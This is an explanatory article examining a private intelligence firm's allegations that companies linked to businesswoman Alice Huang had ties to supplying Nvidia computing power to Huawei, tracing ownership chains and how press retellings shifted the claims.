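# The Tesari investigation of Alice Huang and the alleged supply of Nvidia computing power to Huawei

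## The people, the companies and the data-centre business

On 12 November 2026 CNBC, the American business news channel, reported allegations by Tesari, a private intelligence firm, that companies linked to the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang had ties to the supply of Nvidia computing power to Huawei. Nvidia is the American company whose chips run much of the world's artificial intelligence, and Huawei is a Chinese technology group that has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019. Computing power means the use of processors to run calculations, which a customer can rent without owning chips. The findings are a private firm's allegations about a living person, and no court or government agency issued them. Their strength depends on details such as who held shares in which company in which year, and what exactly a data centre was selling to its customer.

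### Alice Huang

Little public information exists about Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, and most of it comes from fund-industry databases and company registers. The Chinese financial publication Caixin reports that she is about 42, according to CNA's *Alice Huang, Chinese businesswoman tied to Nvidia CEO* (2026).

Huang seems to have started in finance. The Associated Press' *Alice Huang, who reportedly had an affair with Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that she worked at HSBC's private banking arm in Hong Kong and at CITIC Securities, a Chinese investment bank, though neither employer immediately answered the agency's questions and the agency could not reach her. An entry in a Chinese private-fund database, which AsiaOne's *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026) describes second-hand, lists her as assistant to the president of HSBC's private banking division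 and then vice-president at CITIC Securities. It also lists an earlier career as a television reporter for Hunan TV and the state broadcaster CCTV, but this is doubtful, because an executive at Hunan TV told the New York Post he or she did not know of her, and the paper found no profile of her on CCTV's website.

Huang's time at Shanghai Hexi, an investment firm, is better documented. According to the Associated Press, which drew on the firm's own social media posts and a private-equity database, she held senior posts there from around 2015 to 2017, including deputy general manager, executive director and member of the investment committee. Zhou (2026) writes in *Alice Huang's Rise* that her career began at Shanghai Hexi, which would rule out earlier jobs at the two banks. Both accounts agree that she worked at the firm, which is the part of her early career relevant to Tesari's findings.

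Kang Wei, a former fund-company manager, founded Shanghai Hexi in 2010. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) identifies Kang as Alice Huang's husband. The firm began by trading shares. According to Zhou, it then took controlling stakes in listed companies, made deals in computer-games businesses, and moved into data centres and, in recent years, into computing power sold abroad. The same investors and partnerships were behind many of these deals. This history partly explains how a banker came to run a company that buys AI chips. In 2018, in a case unrelated to chips, China's securities regulator fined Shanghai Hexi 17.7 million yuan (about $2.7 million) and Kang 400,000 yuan over an undisclosed shareholding in a listed company.

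The registers show Alice Huang moving into cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over a network, in March 2023. That month the Singapore company Megaspeed, previously the overseas arm of a Chinese games developer, took its present name, and its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a company in the British Virgin Islands. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that researches global security, dates her control of Megaspeed from then. A Reuters profile, published by The Business Times as *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman accused of spying* (2026), also describes her as the controlling shareholder. Reuters reviewed more than 30 financial records, corporate filings and company documents for the profile.

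Huang was the registered owner of Megaspeed only briefly. By November 2023 the company no longer listed her as a director, and her shares had gone to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman, according to the Associated Press. AsiaOne names the buyer as a company called Swiftdata, and neither outlet explains the difference. Huang remained a public face of Megaspeed as a senior executive and managing director until August 2025, when the company says she left. Culper Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a company's share price falls), disputed that she had left. Its May 2026 report cited a Megaspeed employee who called her "actually still our boss". A short seller has a financial interest in such claims, and one employee's remark is weak evidence of control.

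Megaspeed is a large buyer of Nvidia chips and an official Nvidia cloud partner. US authorities have investigated whether it helped Chinese customers get restricted chips, and the Commerce Department blacklisted it on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As of 9 November, no authority had charged Alice Huang with any crime, and AsiaOne noted that there was no public finding that she had personally taken part in illegally diverting chips.

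### Jensen Huang and the spying allegation

Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and is its chief executive. Nvidia was long best known for the graphics chips in gaming computers. Those chips can perform many calculations at once, as AI requires, and by November 2026 investors valued the company at about $4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

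On 8 November Jensen Huang acknowledged an extramarital relationship in a message to employees. He did not name the woman, but press reports identified her as Alice Huang. The New York Times had reported in October that US authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Reuters could not verify the allegation, and Beijing denies it. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, the day CNBC published its report on Tesari, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia says an investigation by independent directors is continuing.

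US officials disagree about the spying allegation. AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026) described White House, FBI and CIA officials as still debating it in late November. *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, which is not a neutral party, reported an FBI assessment that US intelligence does not show Alice Huang to be either an officer of Chinese intelligence (an employee) or an asset (an outsider who helps it). It also reported that the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion.

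On 5 December the New York Times reported that the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, had "broadly confirmed" Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence. Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang's Chinese Spy Ties* (2026) repeated the claim under a headline that omitted "broadly". Clarke (2026), in *No, New York Times*, returns to Ratcliffe's statement that any Chinese national is subject to Chinese law and must share information with the country's intelligence services. Clarke argues that this confirms nothing about Huang in particular, and on the quoted words that is right, because the statement applies to every Chinese citizen.

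Establishing whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence would not show whether Huawei got the use of Nvidia processors, and it would not change Tesari's company records. Jensen Huang discussed chips behind closed doors on 1 December with the chairs of two House committees. According to Xinhua, he told them that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers it believed would do so. Those statements cover what he and Nvidia knew, but not what a buyer, or a buyer's customer, may have done later. They also do not cover data centres inside China that had other owners.

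### Huawei

Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips and rents computing and storage to customers through Huawei Cloud.

Nvidia first named Huawei as a competitor in February 2024, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Lim reports in *Nvidia just indicated perhaps its biggest competitor in China* that Huawei was the only Chinese company to appear in several of the filing's categories, including suppliers of AI chips and providers of cloud computing for AI. The only other Chinese companies named were Baidu and Alibaba. By then, Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, and China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had dropped from as much as 25% to the mid-single digits. Huawei was meanwhile offering its Ascend 910B as a local alternative to the weaker processors that Nvidia had designed to stay within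 the American limits.

By May 2026, Jensen Huang had told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei. eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reported this remark alongside his view that Chinese demand was still large.

Huawei makes its own AI chips, but Huawei Cloud could have a commercial reason to want Nvidia's as well, because a cloud provider has to offer what its customers ask for and a great deal of AI software runs most easily on Nvidia hardware. This is a plausible motive for the supply Tesari alleges, but it is not evidence that the supply took place. The allegation is more serious for Huawei than it would be for most Chinese companies because Huawei is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which controlled exports need a licence.

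### How companies sell AI computing

The basic unit is the chip, a graphics processor that does the heavy arithmetic. Customers seldom use one alone. Manufacturers build the chips into servers, which are powerful computers mounted in racks. A common server design for AI work holds eight graphics processors, plus ordinary processors, memory and networking cards.

Chinese financing records that Reuters examined give a sense of the scale. One transaction listed 128 servers with eight processors each, 1,024 chips in all, at up to $450,000 a server, or about $57.6 million for the lot. The stated computing power was 989 petaflops, which is roughly a billion billion calculations a second and a little under one petaflop per chip. (The records do not establish that these were chips that US rules barred from China, or how the machines got there.)

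Training a large AI model takes many servers working together over fast connections. The servers use a great deal of electricity and give off nearly all of it as heat. A data centre is the building that provides the power, cooling and network lines. The machines inside can belong to the building's owner, a tenant, or a finance company that has never inspected them.

Take one hall with 100 eight-chip servers, and therefore 800 chips. At the top price in the Reuters records the servers would cost $45 million. An operator runs the hall and has one customer. The operator could be in any of these businesses:

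| Business | What the customer pays for | Who owns the 800 chips | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling servers | The machines | The customer, once the sale is complete | The customer |
| Renting out computing power | Time on the machines | The operator | The customer, over a network |
| Colocation | Space, electricity and cooling | The customer, who brought them | The customer |

When the operator sells the servers, the customer owns the 800 chips and can leave them where they are or move them to another city or country. Such a sale tends to leave invoices, delivery notes and, if the servers cross a border, customs records.

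To rent out computing power, the operator buys the 100 servers, keeps them in its hall, and gives the customer a way to log in. The customer, who may be thousands of kilometres away, sends in data and programs and gets results back, and may never learn which rack ran the programs. When the contract ends, the operator can rent the same 800 chips to somebody else. If Huawei Cloud rented this hall, it could in turn rent the computing power to its own clients, and the people running calculations on the chips might have no other connection with Huawei.

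Under colocation, the operator is closer to a landlord. The customer brings its own 100 servers, and the operator supplies the floor space, electricity and cooling. The operator has no claim on the chips, does not choose them, and may not even know what is inside the machines. The rent and electricity bill might look much the same whether the servers contained Nvidia processors or Huawei's Ascend chips.

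In practice companies mix these arrangements. Reuters describes a lease of 128 servers, worth $57 million, to Century Litong, a Chinese company that rents servers to customers. An arm of AVIC, a state-backed aviation and defence group, financed the deal. In an ordinary equipment lease, the finance company keeps legal title while the payments run. If this lease followed that pattern, the AVIC arm would own the servers without using them, Century Litong would operate them, and its customers would run their calculations on them. The building could belong to another company. Who "has" the chips therefore depends on whether the question is about title, possession or use.

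Any claim that a data centre supplied Huawei with Nvidia computing power depends on whether the operator rented out computing power or only space. Suppose undisputed company records show that Huawei Cloud was the main customer of a particular hall. If the operator was renting out computing power, it supplied the chips, and the remaining question is which chips they were. If the business was colocation, the operator supplied a room with electricity for Huawei's own servers, and there may never have been an Nvidia chip in the building. Huawei Cloud would be on the customer list in both cases, so the operator's accounts would be more help. A company that rents out computing power has to carry tens of millions of dollars' worth of servers, or the leases for them, on its books, and a colocation landlord does not.

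## What Tesari and CNBC reported

CNBC based its story on research by Tesari, which traced a chain of shareholdings through Chinese records and gave the material only to CNBC. The story combines these ownership findings with a claim about Nvidia computing power. According to secondhand accounts, that claim comes from documents that CNBC examined.

### Tesari

Tesari AI, or Tesari, investigates companies' business partners in countries where reliable information is hard to get. Its co-founder and chief executive, Elisar Nurmagambet, began his career investigating financial crime, then set up a firm that worked on Russia, China and Central Asia. He had been running Tesari for about a year when he described it on a supply-chain podcast, according to Art of Procurement's *Checkbox Supply Chain Compliance Just Got a Lot More Expensive*. Tesari's clients include private companies and the US government.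 It is unclear whether any client paid for the research on Alice Huang.

On the podcast, Nurmagambet gave Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese origins, as an example of the firm's work. Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion in December 2025, and four months later the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the deal. Nurmagambet says Tesari had warned Meta four months before the collapse, which would put the warning at about the time the purchase closed. He says the firm had noticed that Manus's parent company also made a product that Chinese government agencies use, and that a Chinese commentator had publicly suggested the commerce ministry might step in. Although this is his own account of a success, it shows how Tesari draws inferences by combining company registers with Chinese-language public material. Nurmagambet said that AI gathers and organises the information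 and that people make the final judgement.

Tesari has a commercial interest in stories like CNBC's. The podcast page discusses Bosch, the German engineering company, which paid $36.2 million to the US export-control agency over unlicensed exports to Huawei. Companies worried about having to make a similar payment are likely customers for Tesari, and a television report on hidden ties to Huawei is good publicity for a young firm. This commercial interest is a reason to check Tesari's work, but it does not mean the company records are wrong.

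### How the findings reached CNBC

Tesari found the connections in Chinese corporate records and media reports, according to International Business Times' *Alice Huang Held Stake in Data Center Network* (2026), and CNBC said it had translated and reviewed the material. Such a review can confirm that a document contains what the source claims. It is less reliable for finding omissions, because Tesari chose what to hand over. A reviewer could miss, for example, a later sale of shares or a second person called Huang Le. CNBC may have done more than its reported description suggests.

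The claim that a data centre served Huawei Cloud probably came from a news report or a company's own disclosures, because company registers list shareholders but rarely customers. Tesari does not appear to have published a report, so outsiders cannot match each claim to its source document.

### The claims in the story

The story and its retellings contain seven claims, and they do not all come from the same place.

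| Claim | Who made it | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang part-owned Shanghai Hexi | Tesari | Records that Tesari compiled |
| Shanghai Hexi held part of Century Longteng | Tesari | Tesari's research in corporate records and media reports |
| Century Longteng controlled Shenzhen Yifeng | Tesari | The same research |
| Shenzhen Yifeng's main customer was Huawei Cloud | Tesari, relayed by CNBC | The same research |
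| Companies linked to Alice Huang had ties to the supply of Nvidia computing power to Huawei around December 2023 | CNBC | Documents that CNBC examined |
| Alice Huang knew of the supply or arranged it | Retellings only | None given |
| The supply was illegal | Nobody outright, though one retelling raises the suspicion | None given |

The first four claims form a chain. According to Tesari, Alice Huang became a co-owner of Shanghai Hexi as early as 2016, Hexi held 27% of Century Longteng from 2021 to 2024, and Century Longteng held 50.1% of Shenzhen Yifeng. This chain could have given her a financial interest in the data centre only if she still owned part of Hexi after 2021, and "as early as 2016" gives only a starting date for her ownership.

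The alleged route to Huawei Cloud runs through companies inside mainland China and does not include Megaspeed, which is relevant only as background. Tesari says that in 2019 Alice Huang sold a cloud-computing company called Osmanthus to 7Road, the Chinese games company whose Singapore subsidiary later gave rise to Megaspeed.

A register of shareholders cannot show which processors a data centre contained, so the claim about Nvidia needs other evidence. Journal du Net's *Alice Huang était proche du plus important concurrent chinois de Nvidia* (2026) attributes the claim to documents that CNBC examined. il Giornale's *Caso Jensen Huang, spuntano nuovi legami tra Alice e Huawei* (2026) does much the same, but does not name the companies that supplied the computing power, the chip model or the quantity. It is also unclear whether CNBC got the documents from Tesari or elsewhere. Both outlets date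 the supply to around December 2023, when Alice Huang and Jensen Huang first appeared together in public, but this timing is not evidence of what a data centre was selling.

International Business Times gave a different impression, reporting in a subheading that the investigation had "uncovered no evidence of unauthorized Nvidia chip transfers". This is compatible with the claim about computing power, since a data centre can rent out the use of its processors without transferring any chips, and it may have bought them lawfully. But the two versions differ considerably in seriousness. In one, Alice Huang had a financial interest in a data centre that served a competitor of Nvidia, while in the other, companies linked to her helped that competitor use Nvidia's technology.

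Neither version establishes that Alice Huang knew about any such supply. An investor can own part of a firm without knowing what a data centre two companies further down the chain sells. Shanghai Hexi reportedly guaranteed loans for the Shenzhen data centre, which is the closest the story comes to showing deeper involvement. A guarantor must repay the debt if the borrower fails to, so it has good reason to ask who the borrower's customers are. The guarantee is therefore relevant to what Hexi's managers may have known, but it is relevant to Alice Huang only if she took part in the decision or heard about it.

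### Andersen's call for an investigation

The strongest statement from Tesari came from Brian Andersen, its vice-president for national security applications. He spent 20 years at Homeland Security Investigations, a US agency that investigates smuggling and other cross-border crime, and was a supervisory special agent there. In the Italian version that il Giornale printed, he said that the activity Tesari had found in its analysis of Alice Huang's network justified an investigation on grounds of national security and non-proliferation. (Non-proliferation here means preventing the spread of sensitive technology.)

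Calling for an investigation is a weaker claim than asserting a crime, because investigators can open a case on suspicion, while American prosecutors must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt to convict someone. Many investigations end without a charge, sometimes because the suspicious facts have an innocent explanation. On the podcast, Andersen described investigative work as a series of questions in which each answer either settles the matter or raises another question. By that description, the ownership chain is a reason to ask what Shenzhen Yifeng sold to Huawei Cloud.

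Andersen's career makes him a credible judge of what might interest his former colleagues, but he no longer works with them, and his remark did not open a case. He was also assessing his own employer's findings.

After quoting Andersen, il Giornale added that this was enough to suspect export-control violations, conspiracy and smuggling. It did not make clear whether the suspicion was Andersen's, CNBC's or its own, so the list of offences cannot be assumed to be part of his statement.

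### How the wording changed

Outlets in five languages had retold the story by the following morning. Many were careful about the shareholdings. ПРАЙМ, a Russian business news agency, wrote in the headline of *СМИ* (2026) that Alice Huang "may have held" stakes in companies benefiting Huawei. Journal du Net was equally cautious in its text, but its headline called her "close" to Nvidia's most important Chinese competitor, a description that a shareholding through a chain of companies does little to support.

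Sky TG24's *Nvidia, media* (2026) also used the conditional, saying that the link could raise doubts about Alice Huang's intentions and questions about how much Jensen Huang knew, but it did not claim to resolve either.

The word "benefiting" is vague in this story, and translation made it vaguer. Sky TG24 wrote that the companies had benefited from Huawei, then in the next sentence that they had favoured it. Both would be true of almost any supplier, including a company that rents out data-centre space.

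The phrase "may have held" casts doubt on the ownership, which company records can largely settle. Some outlets were firmer about the supply of Nvidia computing power, which is harder to establish. Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang linked to businesses that worked with Nvidia's Chinese competitor Huawei* (2026) had a mild headline, but its summary described "firms that supplied Nvidia computing power to Huawei" and attributed this to CNBC at the end. Journal du Net relayed that linked companies had been tied to the supply, wording that could cover a lender or a landlord as well as the supplier.

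The strongest allegation appeared in Patrika News (2026), an Indian Hindi-language outlet. Its summary said Alice Huang had been accused of helping to transfer Nvidia computing capacity to Huawei through Chinese companies, and attributed the accusation to CNBC, based on Tesari's investigation. This presents a finding about companies as an allegation about her personal conduct. The longer account in il Giornale, which traces the ownership chain company by company, attributes no such allegation to either CNBC or Tesari. The Italian paper itself speculated that her corporate ties might have connected American technology with Chinese industrial interests. It also stated as fact that she was a spy, although US officials were still divided on that question weeks later.

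*Компания участника рейтингов Forbes выявила китайский след в истории главы NVIDIA* (2026), from Forbes.kz, the Kazakh edition of the business magazine, gives Tesari's founder the most credit but makes a narrower claim. Its summary says that he, with his surname spelled Nurmagambetov, and his team found a chain of Chinese companies between Alice Huang and a data centre that had served Huawei. The summary does not mention Nvidia computing power.

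Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Firm Linked to Alice Huang Acquired Banned Nvidia Chips* (2026) relayed a separate Bloomberg report, dated 13 November, that a Chinese company linked to Huang had acquired restricted Nvidia chips. This claim concerns a company obtaining hardware and needs its own evidence.

### Responses

No reply to this story is known from Alice Huang, Nvidia, Huawei, Megaspeed, Shanghai Hexi, Century Longteng or Shenzhen Yifeng, and neither Sky TG24 nor il Giornale published one. The lack of a published reply is not an admission, and some of them may have replied, because outlets that summarise another newsroom's story often leave out denials and refusals to comment.

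Two of the companies have answered other allegations. Three days after CNBC's report, Megaspeed announced an internal investigation led by outside lawyers and said that Alice Huang had left in 2025, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). Its statement about her departure does not address who owned Shanghai Hexi or what Shenzhen Yifeng sold to Huawei Cloud.

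Nvidia said in early December that it had followed the rules and would strengthen its chip tracking. It was responding to a New York Times investigation into nearly 400 servers at Chinese companies. Singapore's Straits Times republished the investigation as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026).

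## Company records linking Alice Huang to a data centre used by Huawei

Tesari describes two chains of companies, one from Osmanthus to Megaspeed and the other from Shanghai Hexi through Century Longteng to Shenzhen Yifeng and its customer, Huawei Cloud. Outsiders can check part of the second chain without relying on Tesari, because Century Longteng's parent company was Century Huatong (世纪华通), a Chinese games company that is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange and has to publish its larger deals and guarantees.

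### From Osmanthus to Megaspeed

Alice Huang was based in Hong Kong when she reportedly sold Osmanthus to 7Road in 2019, according to Journal du Net. If Tesari is right about the sale, she had already done business with 7Road when she took over its former Singapore subsidiary, Megaspeed, in 2023, which could explain why she was the buyer.

Tesari nonetheless describes Osmanthus and Megaspeed as separate companies, and says 7Road bought Osmanthus and parted with Megaspeed. il Giornale and China Money Network, a news site that covers Chinese investment, both repeat this history, but neither reports that Osmanthus's staff, contracts or machines moved to Singapore. Neither reports how much 7Road paid for Osmanthus or in what form. Payment in shares, unlike cash, would have left Alice Huang with an interest in 7Road after 2019.

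### From Shanghai Hexi to Shenzhen Yifeng

The best independent evidence for the Hexi chain is Century Huatong's *关于控股子公司对深圳数据中心项目投资的公告* (2023), a stock-exchange filing about its investment in the Shenzhen data centre. It confirms the chain from Century Longteng downwards, but the evidence linking Alice Huang to Century Longteng still comes from Tesari.

| Date | Step | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
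| 2016 | Alice Huang is a co-owner of Shanghai Hexi | Tesari |
| 2021 | Shanghai Hexi acquires 27% of Century Longteng | Tesari |
| December 2021 | Century Longteng's agreement to buy into the Shenzhen project takes effect | Century Huatong |
| 28 February 2022 | The purchase enters the company register, giving Century Longteng 50.1% of the project | Century Huatong |
| May 2022 | Shenzhen Yifeng wins an order from Huawei Cloud | Century Huatong |
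| January 2023 | Century Huatong's board backs a second phase, with the first still under construction | Century Huatong |
| 2024 | Shanghai Hexi gives up its stake in Century Longteng | Tesari |

Shanghai Hexi reportedly bought into Century Longteng in 2021, before Shenzhen Yifeng had won Huawei Cloud's order and before Century Longteng completed its purchase of the Shenzhen project in February 2022. Hexi therefore does not appear to have been buying a share of an existing Huawei supplier, though it may have known that the order and the purchase were coming. Its stake could have given it an indirect interest in the data centre only from about February 2022 until it left in 2024.

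Century Longteng had a large business that did not involve Huawei. *关于增加2023年度日常关联交易预计的公告* (2023), a July announcement by its parent company, Century Huatong, raised the forecast of Century Longteng's sales that year to a subsidiary of Tencent, the Chinese internet group, by up to 1.1 billion yuan. By comparison, the first phase of the Shenzhen centre had a construction budget of 900 million yuan. An investor in Century Longteng was therefore buying into a data-centre developer with several interests, including the Shenzhen centre.

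Century Longteng held its 50.1% of Shenzhen Yifeng indirectly. It paid 550.64 million yuan for 50.56% of a holding company, Yifeng Industrial, which owned about 99.1% of Shenzhen Yifeng. Shenzhen Yifeng's subsidiary Yixun was building the centre in Shenzhen's Guangming district, with a planned floor area of about 160,000 square metres. The land and buildings apparently belonged to another company in January 2023, because Century Longteng had a conditional right to buy 50.1% of their owner for 601.2 million yuan.

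### Who held the 27%

Century Huatong's January 2023 filing does not mention Shanghai Hexi, but it lists the ultimate shareholders of Yixun, the company building the data centre. Century Huatong indirectly held 31.56%, Wuxi Feiye Investment held 13.53%, and a venture-capital firm from Songjiang, a district of Shanghai, held 5.01%. These holdings add up to exactly 50.1%, so they evidently ran through Century Longteng. Dividing each by 50.1% gives stakes in Century Longteng of about 63% for Century Huatong, 27% for Wuxi Feiye and 10% for the Songjiang firm.

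Century Longteng did have a 27% shareholder, as Tesari says, but under the name Wuxi Feiye. The three holdings add up to the whole company, so Shanghai Hexi could not have held a separate 27% at that date. Hexi probably invested through Wuxi Feiye. Investment firms often hold stakes through subsidiaries or partnerships set up for one deal, and Zhou describes affiliated companies and partnerships of this kind throughout Hexi's dealings. The matching percentage is good circumstantial evidence, but it does not prove who owned Wuxi Feiye. Tesari may well have a register entry that does, and publishing it would settle the question.

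This adds a company to the chain and could reduce Alice Huang's interest. If Hexi shared ownership of Wuxi Feiye with outside investors, Hexi's own share of Century Longteng was below 27%.

### How much of the data centre she could have owned

Finding an indirect interest means multiplying the percentages along the chain. Taking Tesari's figures as correct, Shanghai Hexi's interest in Shenzhen Yifeng was 27% of 50.1%, or about 13.5%. Alice Huang's part of that depends on how much of Hexi she owned, and neither Tesari's findings as relayed nor Zhou's history of the firm gives a figure. The calculation can therefore only show a range:

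| Assumed share of Shanghai Hexi | Resulting interest in Shenzhen Yifeng |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 13.5% |

If Shenzhen Yifeng paid out 100 yuan in profit, about 50 yuan would go to Century Longteng. If every company passed on all it received, Hexi would get 13.5 yuan. Alice Huang would get 6.8 yuan of that if she owned half of Hexi, which is purely an assumption. The 100% row shows the maximum, and her share must have been lower if she was a co-owner, as Tesari says. Kang Wei, Hexi's founder and reportedly her husband, may have owned much of the rest. In that case, the couple's combined interest would have been closer to 13.5% than hers alone.

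All of these figures apply only if she still owned part of Hexi between 2022 and 2024. Her known role in running the firm ended around 2017, about four years before it reportedly invested in Century Longteng, although she could have kept her shares.

Hexi managed funds for outside investors and may have bought the 27% with their money. If so, most of the profit would have belonged to those investors, and Hexi's owners would have earned fees and perhaps a share of the gains. The South Korean news site Newsway described Alice Huang's holding as indirect, and the evidence shows no more than that. Newsway also noted that nobody had confirmed a specific illegal act.

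### Why 50.1% gives control and 27% normally does not

Shareholders in a Chinese limited company normally vote in proportion to their capital. Ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes. These include choosing the directors, who then appoint the managers. The most serious changes, such as rewriting the company's articles, merging it or closing it down, need two-thirds.

Century Longteng's 50.56% stake in Yifeng Industrial therefore gave it the deciding vote on ordinary business. The other shareholder, the partnership Shenzhen Sanjie, held 49.44%, which allowed it to block a merger but not to choose the board.

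A 27% shareholder was in a much weaker position at Century Longteng. Century Huatong could win any ordinary vote alone with its 63%. With the Songjiang firm's 10% it would have 73%, enough to pass the serious changes as well, so if those two agreed, the 27% shareholder could not block any decision put to a shareholder vote.

A company can control another through a chain of majority holdings even if its share of the profits is below half. Century Huatong's interest in the builder of the data centre was only 31.56%, while Shenzhen Sanjie's was 48.99%, but Century Huatong treated the builder as a subsidiary under its control because it had a majority at each level of ownership. Hexi did not have a majority at any level, if the percentages in the filing are a guide to its votes.

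Private agreements sometimes change this by giving a minority investor a board seat or a veto over large contracts. The purchase agreement for Yifeng Industrial, for example, left the choice of managers to a separate shareholders' agreement. Hexi could have negotiated such rights at Century Longteng, but nobody has reported that it did.

### The reported loan guarantee

Shanghai Hexi also guaranteed the loans that financed the Shenzhen data centre, according to il Giornale and China Money Network, relaying CNBC. Unlike a shareholding, a guarantee carries no votes or right to profits, but it can cost the guarantor far more than a shareholder could lose.

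Century Huatong planned to spend 2 billion yuan on the two phases in Shenzhen and to borrow about 70% of it. Yixun was to apply for a credit line of up to 1.355 billion yuan, with loan terms of up to 12 years. Yixun's debts were already more than 70% of its assets, according to Century Huatong's filing on the guarantees, so the parent company needed its shareholders' approval to guarantee the loans.

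Neither of the relayed accounts gives the amount Hexi guaranteed, so these figures only illustrate its possible exposure. Century Longteng put 252.8 million yuan of new capital into the project. A 27% shareholder that paid its full share would have contributed about 68 million yuan, which is the most it could lose on that contribution. If it also guaranteed the credit line in proportion to its 13.5% indirect interest, it would be liable for up to about 183 million yuan more. A guarantee of the whole line would expose it to 1.355 billion yuan, plus interest.

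A guarantor can also have to pay for reasons that have little to do with the borrower's business. Century Huatong gave an example in a December 2022 filing about a different data centre, in Shanghai, for which it had guaranteed about 2.19 billion yuan of debt. Its partner there, the investment group GLP, could demand a sale of the project if the centre missed certain targets. Lenders might then call in their loans early, and Century Huatong would have to cover what it had guaranteed. It had also pledged bank deposits as security and warned that it might have to add more.

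A guarantee would have given Hexi a direct interest in Huawei Cloud's order, because the borrower would repay its lenders largely from customer payments. Century Huatong warned investors that late delivery in Shenzhen could mean compensating the customer. Selling shares does not by itself release the seller from a guarantee, so Hexi may have remained responsible for the loans after its exit from Century Longteng in 2024.

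However, lenders to Chinese data centres routinely ask shareholders for guarantees. When the Shanghai project leased 225.68 million yuan of equipment in 2023, all the shareholders of the company concerned planned to guarantee the payments in proportion to their stakes, according to Century Huatong's July filing. If Hexi did the same in Shenzhen, its guarantee shows that it was an ordinary shareholder in a heavily indebted project. A guarantee well above its share would be more revealing, because Hexi would have been carrying risk for the other owners and would presumably have wanted something in return.

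In its January 2023 filing, Century Huatong names itself as a guarantor but does not mention Hexi as one. It had agreed in June 2022 to guarantee 360 million yuan of the loan for buying into the project and 100 million yuan of debts connected with Shenzhen Yifeng's work for Huawei Cloud. The filing also names Shenzhen Yifeng and a company controlled by Liu Xuping as co-borrowers that would share responsibility for the new credit line. Hexi may have guaranteed a different loan, or promised to reimburse Century Huatong for part of any loss. The loan documents would be more useful for checking the claim that Hexi was a guarantor than for any other claim in the Hexi chain.

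### What joins the two chains

The Megaspeed and Hexi chains have a connection besides Alice Huang: Century Huatong, the parent of Century Longteng, and 7Road, the former parent of Megaspeed, were business partners. In March 2021 they and a third investor agreed to sell 50.1% of Shanghai Longrui, the company developing the Shanghai data centre, to GLP for 4 billion yuan. Century Huatong's reply to questions from the stock exchange lists 7Road's Shenzhen company among the signatories. The two companies held the project through a partnership called Century 7Road Smart Cloud (世纪七道智慧云), which combined their names.

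Shanghai Hexi had links to both groups. According to Zhou, Century Huatong and 7Road appear one after the other in the same network of investors around Hexi and Kang Wei. The two chains therefore originated in the same business circle, which had moved from computer games into data centres some years before Megaspeed took its present name.

That makes Alice Huang's appearance in both chains less surprising. Someone who invests alongside a group of companies and is married to one of its financiers is likely to appear in several of its ventures, even if no plan connects them. The overlap means that people at Megaspeed and Century Longteng could easily have known each other. But the joint sale was of a data centre in Shanghai, two years before Megaspeed separated from 7Road. It is not evidence that Megaspeed sent chips, money or customers to Shenzhen Yifeng, and Tesari's findings, as relayed,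 contain no such claim.

### What company registers record and what they miss

China's public company register is good evidence of formal ownership. For a limited company, it lists the shareholders and the capital each has promised to contribute, the directors and other officers, and the legal representative, who is empowered to sign for the company. It also records pledges, in which a shareholder offers shares to a lender as security. Entries are dated, so an investigator can say that a firm held a stake from 2021 to 2024. A person can be harder to identify than a company because the public entry gives a name but no identity number.

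The best-known gap in company records is the use of nominees, who hold shares in their own names under private agreements to pass the profits, and often the votes, to someone else. Chinese courts generally uphold such agreements between the people who made them, but the register shows only the nominee. A search could therefore miss shares that a nominee held for Alice Huang, or credit her with shares that she held for another person.

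Shanghai Hexi once controlled shares that it did not formally own. It traded one listed company's shares through several accounts, and China's securities regulator later fined it for failing to disclose the holding. One of its funds put up 50 million yuan and obtained another 150 million yuan of financing from CITIC Securities under a swap, a contract that passes the gains and losses on shares to someone who does not own them. Hexi then sent CITIC Securities the trading instructions. By March 2015, Zhou reports, the accounts together held 8.3% of the company, above the 5% at which Hexi should have announced the holding. The case concerned stock-market trading rather than a stake in a private company, and is not evidence about Alice Huang's conduct, but it is a reason not to assume that the registered owner was in control.

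Chinese company records also leave a gap when owners hold their stakes through foreign companies. After the 2021 sale, Century Huatong kept its 49.9% of the Shanghai data centre through a fund in the Cayman Islands. The Chinese register would show only a foreign company, whose owners could not be identified without another document. Century Huatong had to disclose the arrangement because its shares trade publicly, but Shanghai Hexi is a private firm and has no comparable duty.

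Loan guarantees seldom appear on the public register. Chinese companies report them to the authorities in an annual return but can keep that part private, so the claim about Hexi's guarantee probably came from a filing or a loan document. The register also does not show who ran the business from day to day, who negotiated with Huawei Cloud, who chose the equipment, or whether a shareholder in Shanghai ever asked about the negotiations or the equipment. That information would have to come from board minutes, contracts, emails or witnesses.

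### Century Longteng and Century Litong

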